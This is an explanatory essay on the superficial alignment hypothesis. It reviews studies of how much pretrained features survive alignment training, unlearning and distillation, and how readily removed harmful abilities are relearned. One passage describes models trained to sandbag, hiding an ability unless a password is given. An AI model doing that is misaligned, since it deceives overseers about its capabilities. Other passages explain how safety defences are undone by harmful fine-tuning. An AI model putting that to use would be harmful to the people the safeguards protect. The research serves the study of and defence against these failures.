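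The judges compared answers to open-ended questions, where style matters a lot, so the result is weak evidence about harder skills. LIMA was also less reliable on safety. Its training data included 13 answers that partly or fully declined a harmful request, and it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

### How the base model ranks the aligned model's tokens

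A more direct test is to measure how often the aligned model chooses a token that the base model wouldn't have chosen. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had an aligned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked where the aligned model's next token ranked in the base model's predictions.

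| Category | Rank in the base model | Share for Llama-2-7B and its chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4 or lower | 7.8% |

Lin and colleagues tested three pairs of models with about 7 billion weights each: Llama-2 with Llama-2-Chat, Llama-2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. They report that 5% to 7% of tokens shifted across the pairs, slightly below the 7.8% implied by their other figures for Llama-2-Chat. They list only Llama-2-Chat as trained on human feedback, and the other two tuned models as trained by supervised fine-tuning. A low share of shifted tokens can therefore occur without preference training or a KL penalty.

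Many of the shifted tokens set the tone or structure of the answer, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember". Others begin a refusal or a warning, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Most of the facts came at unshifted positions. In an answer about dogs, for example, the base model would also have chosen "Chihuahua" and most of the details about its size, given the words before them. The two models' predictions grew more alike further into the answer, as they do in refusals.

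The ranking misses some of what training changes. A token that was already the base model's top-ranked token counts as unshifted even if training raises its probability from 30% to 99%. When DPO replaced a swear word with "work" as GPT-2's top-ranked token after "You are such a piece of", the change counted only as marginal because "work" had already ranked second.

#### Prompting instead of training

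If the base model already ranks most of the right tokens first, a good prompt might be enough to make it behave like an assistant. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, which consists of general instructions and three sample answers in the style of an assistant. They asked GPT models to score answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table shows the average scores.

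| Base model | Simple prompt | URIAL | Tuned version of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 1.57 with the simple prompt to 4.29 with URIAL, and to 4.97 with eight sample answers. The chat version scored 5.00.

A prompt changes the activations at later positions but not the weights. URIAL therefore shows that a shift in activations can make a base model answer far more safely while its pretrained features stay intact. It doesn't show that training on human feedback produces the same shift. The scores also favour the qualities that the sample answers demonstrate, and Lin and colleagues say that coding and mathematics may still need training.

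### Retraining only the last step

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from a change to its output layer, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. With everything below that layer frozen, the scores for an input $x$ are

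$$(W_b+\Delta W)\,f_b(x)=W_bf_b(x)+\Delta W\,f_b(x),$$

where $f_b$ stands for the base model's layers and $W_b$ for its output matrix. They trained only $\Delta W$, to bring the base model's next-token probabilities close to the aligned model's.

| Test | 7B base | 7B, new output layer | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B, new output layer | 13B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
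| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxicity score (Toxigen) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful answers (AdvBench) | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

In both sizes of Llama-2, the new output layer accounted for all of the improvement in toxicity and safety. On average, it accounted for 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 58% of the improvement in maths.

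On a problem about the price of pastries, the base model with the new output layer set out the solution step by step, much as the chat model did, but added \$204, \$160 and \$330 to get \$894. The chat model got the correct total, \$694. The base model favored 8 as the first digit of the total even when given the chat model's own working. That digit determined whether the answer was right, so the base model was missing something other than style.

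The toxicity and safety results bear on the second claim in the argument for offsets, that small changes suffice. The new term $\Delta W f_b(x)$ adds a correction to the base model's scores and leaves every feature below the output layer unchanged. Llama-2 can therefore stop giving toxic answers to these prompts without losing any of the features that would produce them. But the correction isn't tiny, since the output layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights. Chen and colleagues also trained the correction to copy the chat model's outputs, so it doesn't show how the chat model itself avoids toxic text.

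The same experiment raises a doubt about LIMA, whose thousand examples may teach a model to be helpful without teaching it when to refuse. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on those examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 66% to 84%. With URIAL instead, it fell to 7%.

### Where more training keeps helping

If alignment only teaches style, performance should level off after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of maths, coding, instruction-following and multi-step question data. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly in proportion to $D^{1/b}$ for some constant $b$. If $b$ were 5, doubling the data would raise accuracy by about 15%.

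They also sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors continued to fall with more data.

Another of their experiments suggests that judges can miss this difference. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 maths problems. The first model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, it preferred the LIMA-style answer 84.4% of the time and the other 0.24%. *LIMA*'s evidence for the hypothesis also came from preference judgments, although people made most of them and few of the questions had a single right answer.

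Fine-tuning can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended and wrote a direct question and a multi-step question about each. They taught the events to the base model and to a version they had first trained on multi-step questions that contained none of the new facts.

| Model | Direct question, before | Direct question, after | Multi-step question, before | Multi-step question, after |
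|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8% | 65% | 12% | 37% |
| Trained on multi-step questions | 32% | 81% | 27% | 55% |

These results contradict the claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, but not the weaker claim that nearly all of it does, since 100 events is very little compared with what pretraining teaches. The steady gains in maths are harder to interpret because fine-tuning might teach new reasoning or might make the model use what it already has more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. Their experiments used only supervised fine-tuning.

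#### Models that think aloud

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are a harder case for the hypothesis. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version of the token comparison on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They had smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 billion weights, predict each next token of the 32B model's answers, and counted a mismatch whenever the smaller model's top prediction differed.

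Mismatches between an ordinary instruction-following model and its base model became rarer as the answer went on and stayed rare. The mismatch rate between the reasoning model and the small models without reasoning training dropped to about 20%, then rose again and stayed around 30%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following.

The two models in that comparison differ greatly in size, which could cause mismatches. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reasoning training had few mismatches throughout. That model had trained on similar data and may have matched the larger one because it had learned the same phrases.

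Style could also explain much of the persistent mismatch. Many of the mismatched tokens were words like "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", and the mismatch rate dropped from about 40% at the start of a sentence to 15% after a few words. A model that often writes "wait" will keep producing mismatches throughout a long answer, regardless of where its mathematical ability came from.

Li and colleagues then let the large model start sentences and a small model finish them. On four sets of difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, the pair kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance with 30% to 50% less computation. The sentence openings must affect more than style, because they guide a weaker model towards the right answer.

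### A few tokens that decide the answer

DeepSeek's distilled model learned from another model's answers, whereas *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained by RL on problems whose answers a program can check. The paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. One version was trained with SimpleRL, a recipe based on GRPO, and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and looser limits on how far each update can raise a token's probability.

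The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the base and RL-trained models' predicted probabilities at each position with the average of the two. It ranges from 0 for identical predictions to $\log 2$, or about 0.69. On text written by the RL-trained model, the divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

DAPO's figure also shows that most predictions can stay the same without a KL penalty. The difference between 83% and 98% may not be due to the penalty, because the DAPO model also had looser update limits and solved far more problems. In a separate test with a smaller model and no KL penalty, tightening the update limits alone made the changes sparser.

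Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions. The low shares of shifted tokens in Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct don't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies count different things. The supervised model in the newer study was also trained on another model's long reasoning texts, which were probably further from Qwen's own output.

Where the predictions diverged, RL mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the RL-trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model.

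#### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether these few positions matter, Meng and colleagues had one model write and the other choose the token wherever their predictions diverged by more than a set amount. The table gives the results for AIME 2024, and its counts exclude cases where both models would have chosen the same token.

| Main writer | Tokens swapped in from | Tokens changed per answer | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
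|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing about one in 26 of the base model's tokens with the SimpleRL model's choices raised its accuracy to the SimpleRL model's level, and replacing a similar number of the SimpleRL model's tokens with the base model's choices removed the gain. The swapped tokens were mostly plausible alternatives, and a reader would often see no difference in meaning.

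This is good evidence that the base model can carry out most of the steps in a correct solution, but weaker evidence that RL taught the model little. The RL-trained model reads the problem and the solution so far before it chooses each token, so its choices can carry information about the problem. Choosing among three likely tokens 38 times can convey up to about 60 bits, while an AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, takes only about 10. The RL-trained model probably doesn't pass on the answer this way, but it could still supply much of the reasoning through these few tokens.

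### What a shared prefix hides

The counts of shifted tokens all come from running one model on text another wrote, so the base model predicts each token from the aligned model's preceding tokens instead of its own. Suppose someone asks for help with a crime, and the aligned model writes a 20-token refusal that begins "I cannot". The base model would have begun with "Sure", but given the first token, "I", it ranks every later token of the refusal first. Only one token in 20, or 5%, counts as shifted, although the base model on its own would have helped with the crime.

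The two models can also diverge early in ordinary answers. For Llama-2-7B, the base model's top-ranked token matches the chat model's at 77.7% of positions. If matches were independent and equally likely at every position, the base model would reproduce the first 10 tokens of the chat model's answer only $0.777^{10}$, or about 8%, of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the models differ most at the start.

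Reading the aligned model's text is still the right way to measure what the KL penalty measures. Meng and colleagues include a proof of the standard identity, which for an aligned model $\pi_a$ and a base model $\pi_b$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_a\,\|\,\pi_b]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi_a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_a(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_b(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big]\Big].$$

The divergence between whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over text from the aligned model. If the average divergence is 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 10 nats, so a typical answer from the aligned model is about 22,000 times as likely under that model as under the base model. Both models could still rank the same token first at nearly every position.

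### Measuring superficiality in bits

Much of the dispute about the hypothesis comes from its loose wording. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that can use the model to reach that level:

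$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

The program might contain a prompt, a few training examples or the weights of an adapter. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. LIMA's thousand examples, URIAL's prompt and low-rank adapters are different ways to write a short program, so they can be compared by length.

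No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones that work. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without a program, none of the three pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and even the longest programs did little better. Some of the gain from the 545-byte program may come from getting the model to present its answer properly.

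Their definition also helps explain the earlier disagreements. A model may reach a good score with very few examples and still need far more to get the last few points, so the continued gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found don't contradict this version of the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a new output layer can learn. When they tried a new output layer on Olmo3-7B, the programs were longer and the scores lower than with other methods.

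They then compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions, after supervised fine-tuning and any later stages. The pretrained Olmo3-7B reached at most 67.6% on GSM8K, and needed a program of about 5 million bits to get there. For post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped, because the models already did well with very short ones. So post-training made existing abilities much easier to reach, consistent with the hypothesis. But it also raised the best score of a smaller model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Post-training for both models included GSM8K's training problems, which could account for part of the improvement.

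### Few shifted tokens don't prove an offset

An offset that acts only in certain contexts should shift few tokens, but so should erasing a rarely used feature. If a feature for insults affects one token in a thousand in ordinary answers, training could delete it completely and shift at most 0.1% of the tokens, too few to notice in a total of 5% to 7%. Prompts that need the feature, like the farm stories in the "pig" example, would make a better test, though outputs alone still couldn't show whether training had erased the feature or offset it.

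An apparent loss of knowledge is ambiguous in the same way. Lin and colleagues asked two models whether Facebook had changed its corporate name. Mistral-7B with the URIAL prompt correctly answered that it had, while Mistral-7B-Instruct said that it had not. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the model forget. The weights may equally still encode the fact, and the model may have only learned to answer differently. The researchers didn't retrain or edit the model to distinguish these explanations.

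The superficial alignment hypothesis could be true even of a model whose training erased its unwanted features. Suppose developers overwrite every weight that holds a pretrained model's feature for insults and teach the model to answer politely in numbered lists. All its remaining knowledge and skill would come from pretraining, and alignment would have taught it only a format. But training would have erased the insult feature instead of adding an offset to it.

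Now suppose training leaves the insult feature in place, adds an offset that silences it, and also teaches the model a year of news and a new kind of mathematics. The offset account holds for the insults, but the superficial alignment hypothesis fails for the news and the mathematics. Real training could easily do both, since GPT-2's toxic vectors survived DPO and Llama-3-8B learned new facts from fine-tuning.

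Program length can connect the two questions if we measure the shortest program that restores an unwanted behaviour, rather than one that performs a useful task. In GPT-2 after DPO, the program only has to multiply seven keys by 10. The model has 98,304 keys across all its layers, so identifying one takes about 17 bits and identifying seven takes about 116. With the factor and a few lines of code, the whole program would probably fit in a few hundred bytes. If DPO had erased the toxic vectors, the program would also have to supply their contents, and would be about as long as for a model that had never learned to write toxic text.

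## The same outputs learned from fresh weights: a control for the role of the starting point

In nearly every experiment so far where a pretrained feature survived, training had started from the pretrained weights. To find out how much the starting point contributes, researchers need to keep the training target fixed and change the starting weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, did this with small models. (They are a different group from the one that trained GPT-2 against toxic text.)

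### One teacher, two students

Lee, Foote and colleagues pretrained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They pretrained a second model, the *oracle*, on the English alone. In a parallel experiment with 300-million-weight models, one model learned all four arithmetic operations, and its oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

They then used distillation, which trains a student to reproduce a teacher's next-token probabilities. The oracle was the teacher, and there were two students. One started as a copy of the model that knew Korean, and the other started from random weights. Both trained on the same English and Korean text with the same settings, to minimize

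$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{oracle}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big]\Big].$$

The loss fell close to zero in both students. The pretrained student predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never been trained on it.

For the retraining test, Lee, Foote and colleagues then trained both students and the oracle for 500 steps on Korean, or on multiplication and division mixed with English text. They repeated this at ten learning rates and recorded the best result across those rates at each point.

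| | Pretrained student | Fresh student | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Already hold Korean | Random | Random |
| Trained to | Match the oracle | Match the oracle | Predict English text |
| Relearns Korean | Quickly | Slowly, much like the oracle | Slowly |

The arithmetic models showed the same pattern, but part of their relearning was new learning. The forum post accompanying *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that even the oracle reached 50% on the arithmetic it had never learned.

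### Why the difference comes from the start

In both cases, the loss depends only on outputs. Its derivative with respect to the student's logits at any position is $\pi_\theta-\pi_{\mathrm{oracle}}$. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the oracle gives it 0.02, the difference is 0.28, and gradient descent lowers the logit. Once the student also gives 0.02, the difference is zero, whatever the weights still contain. The loss therefore provides no gradient for removing Korean features that no longer affect the pretrained student's outputs, or for building such features in the fresh student.

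The amount of training doesn't explain the gap. The fresh student had trained on about twice as much text as the oracle, yet the two relearned at similar speeds. A small learning rate doesn't explain it either, though it is the simplest explanation for GPT-2's nearly unchanged weights. The language students trained at a peak rate of 0.0004, the same as in pretraining and 400 times the rate in the GPT-2 experiment. In arithmetic, the pretrained student was distilled for as many steps as it was pretrained, with a higher peak rate during distillation, and it still relearned multiplication quickly. The paper doesn't measure how far the weights moved, so we can't tell whether the old features stayed where they were or survived in an altered form.

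Another possible explanation is that a model that has learned two languages might pick up any further language faster, even if its Korean were gone. To test this, a third student could start from a model pretrained on English and another language, such as Japanese, match the same oracle, and then learn Korean. If it learned more slowly than the student that once knew Korean, the difference would have to come from that student's earlier training on Korean.

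The experiment also uses distillation rather than preference training. Distillation gives the student a full set of target probabilities at every token, and the gradient vanishes when the student matches them. DPO supplies much less information, which should change less of the network, but when preferences are one-sided it has no finite target and can keep changing the weights. The models are also tiny by current standards, and we can't tell from relearning speed which features survived. The pretrained student may have kept its knowledge of Korean grammar, or little more than useful encodings of Korean characters.

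Larger models do learn slowly when they never had the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on such text, more than ten times as long as models given the best existing safeguards after pretraining. The study changed the pretraining data and didn't match the models' outputs, so it supports only the claim that models without the knowledge learn it slowly.

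### Copying a model that only hides the ability

Because a perfect oracle is rarely available, Lee, Foote and colleagues repeated the distillation with teachers that had the unwanted ability and had only learned to suppress it. One suppression method, MaxEnt, trains the model towards a uniform guess on the unwanted material. After 100 steps, the model's loss on Korean had risen from 3.5 to 12.4, about the loss of a uniform guess over the tokenizer's roughly 256,000 tokens, while its loss on English had hardly changed.

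The suppressed models relearned the ability quickly, while fresh students trained on their outputs learned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The ability was in the suppressed models' weights but mostly missing from their outputs, so students trained only on those outputs didn't acquire it.

The result depends on how thoroughly the ability is suppressed in the teacher's outputs. One suppressed arithmetic teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and the first teacher's student relearned faster. Wrong answers can also reveal information. If a teacher has learned that a company has data centres in two cities, it may give both cities a high probability in a sentence about one of them. In another test, the researchers suppressed a small model's ability to tell stories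 involving trees, and the student they distilled from it was still vulnerable to relearning.

A student can pick up a teacher's trait from text that doesn't mention it, which can make the transfer hard to spot. This is called *subliminal learning*. For example, a teacher that prefers some animal can pass on that preference through data from which researchers have removed every explicit reference to the animal. An early explanation assumed that teacher and student share their initial weights, so imitating the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a similar direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that the transfer doesn't require shared initial weights, or even the same architecture. A student trained from fresh weights may therefore still learn more than the teacher's visible behavior.

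### Damaging the weights before distilling

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried starting points between the two extremes. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), first suppresses the ability, then damages the weights, and finally distils the undamaged suppressed model into the damaged copy. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\mathrm{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

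where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a network. In this formula $\beta$ sets the size of the noise and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. With $\alpha=0$ the student starts as the suppressed model, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ it starts from scratch. If a weight is 0.02, its noise is 0.05, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the new weight is $0.4\times0.02+0.06\times0.05=0.011$.

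More damage made relearning slower, as expected if the starting point matters. In the language task, even $\alpha=0.2$ had a noticeable effect, whereas arithmetic needed about 0.55. The longer distillation that came with more damage doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, because the student that started from undamaged weights and matched the oracle also had a full run of distillation and relearned quickly.

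The size of the noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. Shrinking doesn't change the direction of any key or value vector, so a cosine comparison like the one for GPT-2 would show no change right after this step. The old ability probably disappears during distillation, which has to rebuild a broken computation and rebuilds only what affects the outputs.

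To measure the benefit, Lee, Foote and colleagues scored each model from 0 (suppression alone) to 1 (retraining from scratch on filtered data). For example, if relearning brings accuracy to 90% after suppression alone and to 50% after filtering, a model that relearns to 70% scores 0.5. Reaching 0.5 took about 30% of the training steps needed to retrain from scratch, and matching the filtered model took 60% to 80%. These steps come on top of the original pretraining. The advantage over filtering is that developers need to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

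The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a public model, where the goal was to remove knowledge of biology and hacking that could help someone build weapons. With $\alpha=0.25$, the model relearned more slowly, but its score on MMLU, a general exam, fell from 55% to 49%. With $\alpha=0.6$, it scored 25%, the same as guessing among four options. The researchers attribute the poor recovery to distilling on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's developers used for pretraining. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) found an even worse result from starting over with too little data. A model trained from random weights on only the material its developers wanted to keep never learned basic language and scored close to 0%.

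### Training the activations instead of the outputs

If a loss on outputs leaves hidden features alone, a loss on activations might reach them. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed such a loss, RepNoise, to make harmful abilities hard to restore. Let $X$ be a harmful text, $Z$ the activations it causes and $Y$ the model's output. The output depends on the text only through the activations, so

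$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;Z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the activations reveal nothing about the text, neither does the output. The reverse doesn't hold, because an output can be uninformative while the activations behind it remain rich. The RepNoise loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{\mathrm{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{ascent}}.$$

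The first term preserves performance on harmless text, the second pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise at every layer, and the third makes harmful answers less likely. Here too, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only weight this method's terms.

Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat and then fine-tuned the model on harmful answers. The table gives harmfulness scores from 0 to 1 for the mildest and the most intensive of their main runs.

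| Training beforehand | Before fine-tuning | Mildest run | Most intensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| First and last terms only | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| All three terms | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Without its noise term, RepNoise lowered the probability of harmful text mostly in the last layers, while the full loss lowered it throughout the network. Simple classifiers using the activations were also less accurate at telling harmful from harmless text after RepNoise. The defence failed completely when Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers while applying it.

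They read this as deep removal of information, but the loss measures activations, and many sets of weights can produce the same noisy activations. An early layer could detect harmful text and add a large scrambling vector to the residual stream. This could make every later activation on that text useless while leaving the later layers' keys and values unchanged. That would be an offset, and freezing the early layers would prevent it. A commenter on the forum post guessed that RMU, a related method that pushes activations on unwanted text towards a random direction, works this way.

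#### Tests of removal

Later tests mostly suggest that abilities are hidden better rather than erased. The clearest case involves *circuit breaking*, which trains small adapters to turn the activations on harmful text away from their original directions. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applied it to models that already hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Attempts to restore the ability without the password, including fine-tuning, recovered at most 19% of it. The paper still describes the ability as "gated, not destroyed", because the models came within 0.04 of full accuracy when given the password.

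Slow relearning, like any other failed recovery, therefore can't prove erasure. The fresh students are a stronger case because they never had the pretrained weights.

RepNoise has held up poorly. Rosati and colleagues reported that stronger fine-tuning or a different set of harmful questions could defeat it. Lee, Foote and colleagues found that it lost much of its effect as relearning continued in the Korean and arithmetic tasks. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six other defences on four models. In all 72 runs, continued harmful training left the model more harmful than at release. However, some models also became less capable, and one defence kept harmfulness low on one model. The paper didn't test RepNoise, but it cites earlier work in which changes as minor as a new random seed overturned conclusions about RepNoise.

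A successful probe of a network's activations doesn't show that a feature survived training. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that a simple classifier could still pick out a "forgotten" category from a network's activations, even when the network had trained only on the other categories. This may be because general-purpose features can separate categories the network never trained on.

Targeted erasure seems possible but rare. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after brief retraining. Across several methods and models, they found one case in which the target knowledge seemed permanently lost and the rest of the model remained usable. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) also found methods that cut accuracy on the target to 0% but left it fully restorable. It recommends, among other things, resetting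 some layers to fresh weights, which changes the starting point for part of the network.

### What a KL penalty adds to a pretrained start

Nothing in the distillation experiment kept the pretrained student near its original outputs. The loss was the KL divergence from the oracle, so it pushed the student away from its original predictions on Korean text. The ability still survived, so a penalty that pulled the student back towards its original outputs wasn't necessary, though it could have helped.

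Xu and colleagues saw something similar with two of their unlearning methods, which have no KL term or any other term that protects the rest of the model. One raises the loss on the target text, and the other trains on random labels. After repeated rounds at moderate settings, performance collapsed on everything, including material the model was supposed to keep, but brief retraining restored it. With harsher settings, the damage became permanent. A pretrained start therefore protects features only within limits, and a penalty might help by keeping training within them.

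The KL penalty's gradient is zero when training starts from the pretrained weights. In a randomly initialized network, it would be large and would train the network to write like the reference model. Suppose someone distilled the DPO-trained GPT-2 into a randomly initialized network with the same architecture. This student would have to learn any toxic vectors from the teacher's outputs, which still give swear words some probability. A stronger KL penalty in the teacher's training would leave more toxic text for the student to learn from. Distilling teachers trained with different penalty strengths would therefore show how much of a feature the penalty preserves through the outputs, and comparing each student with its teacher would show how much the pretrained weights contribute.
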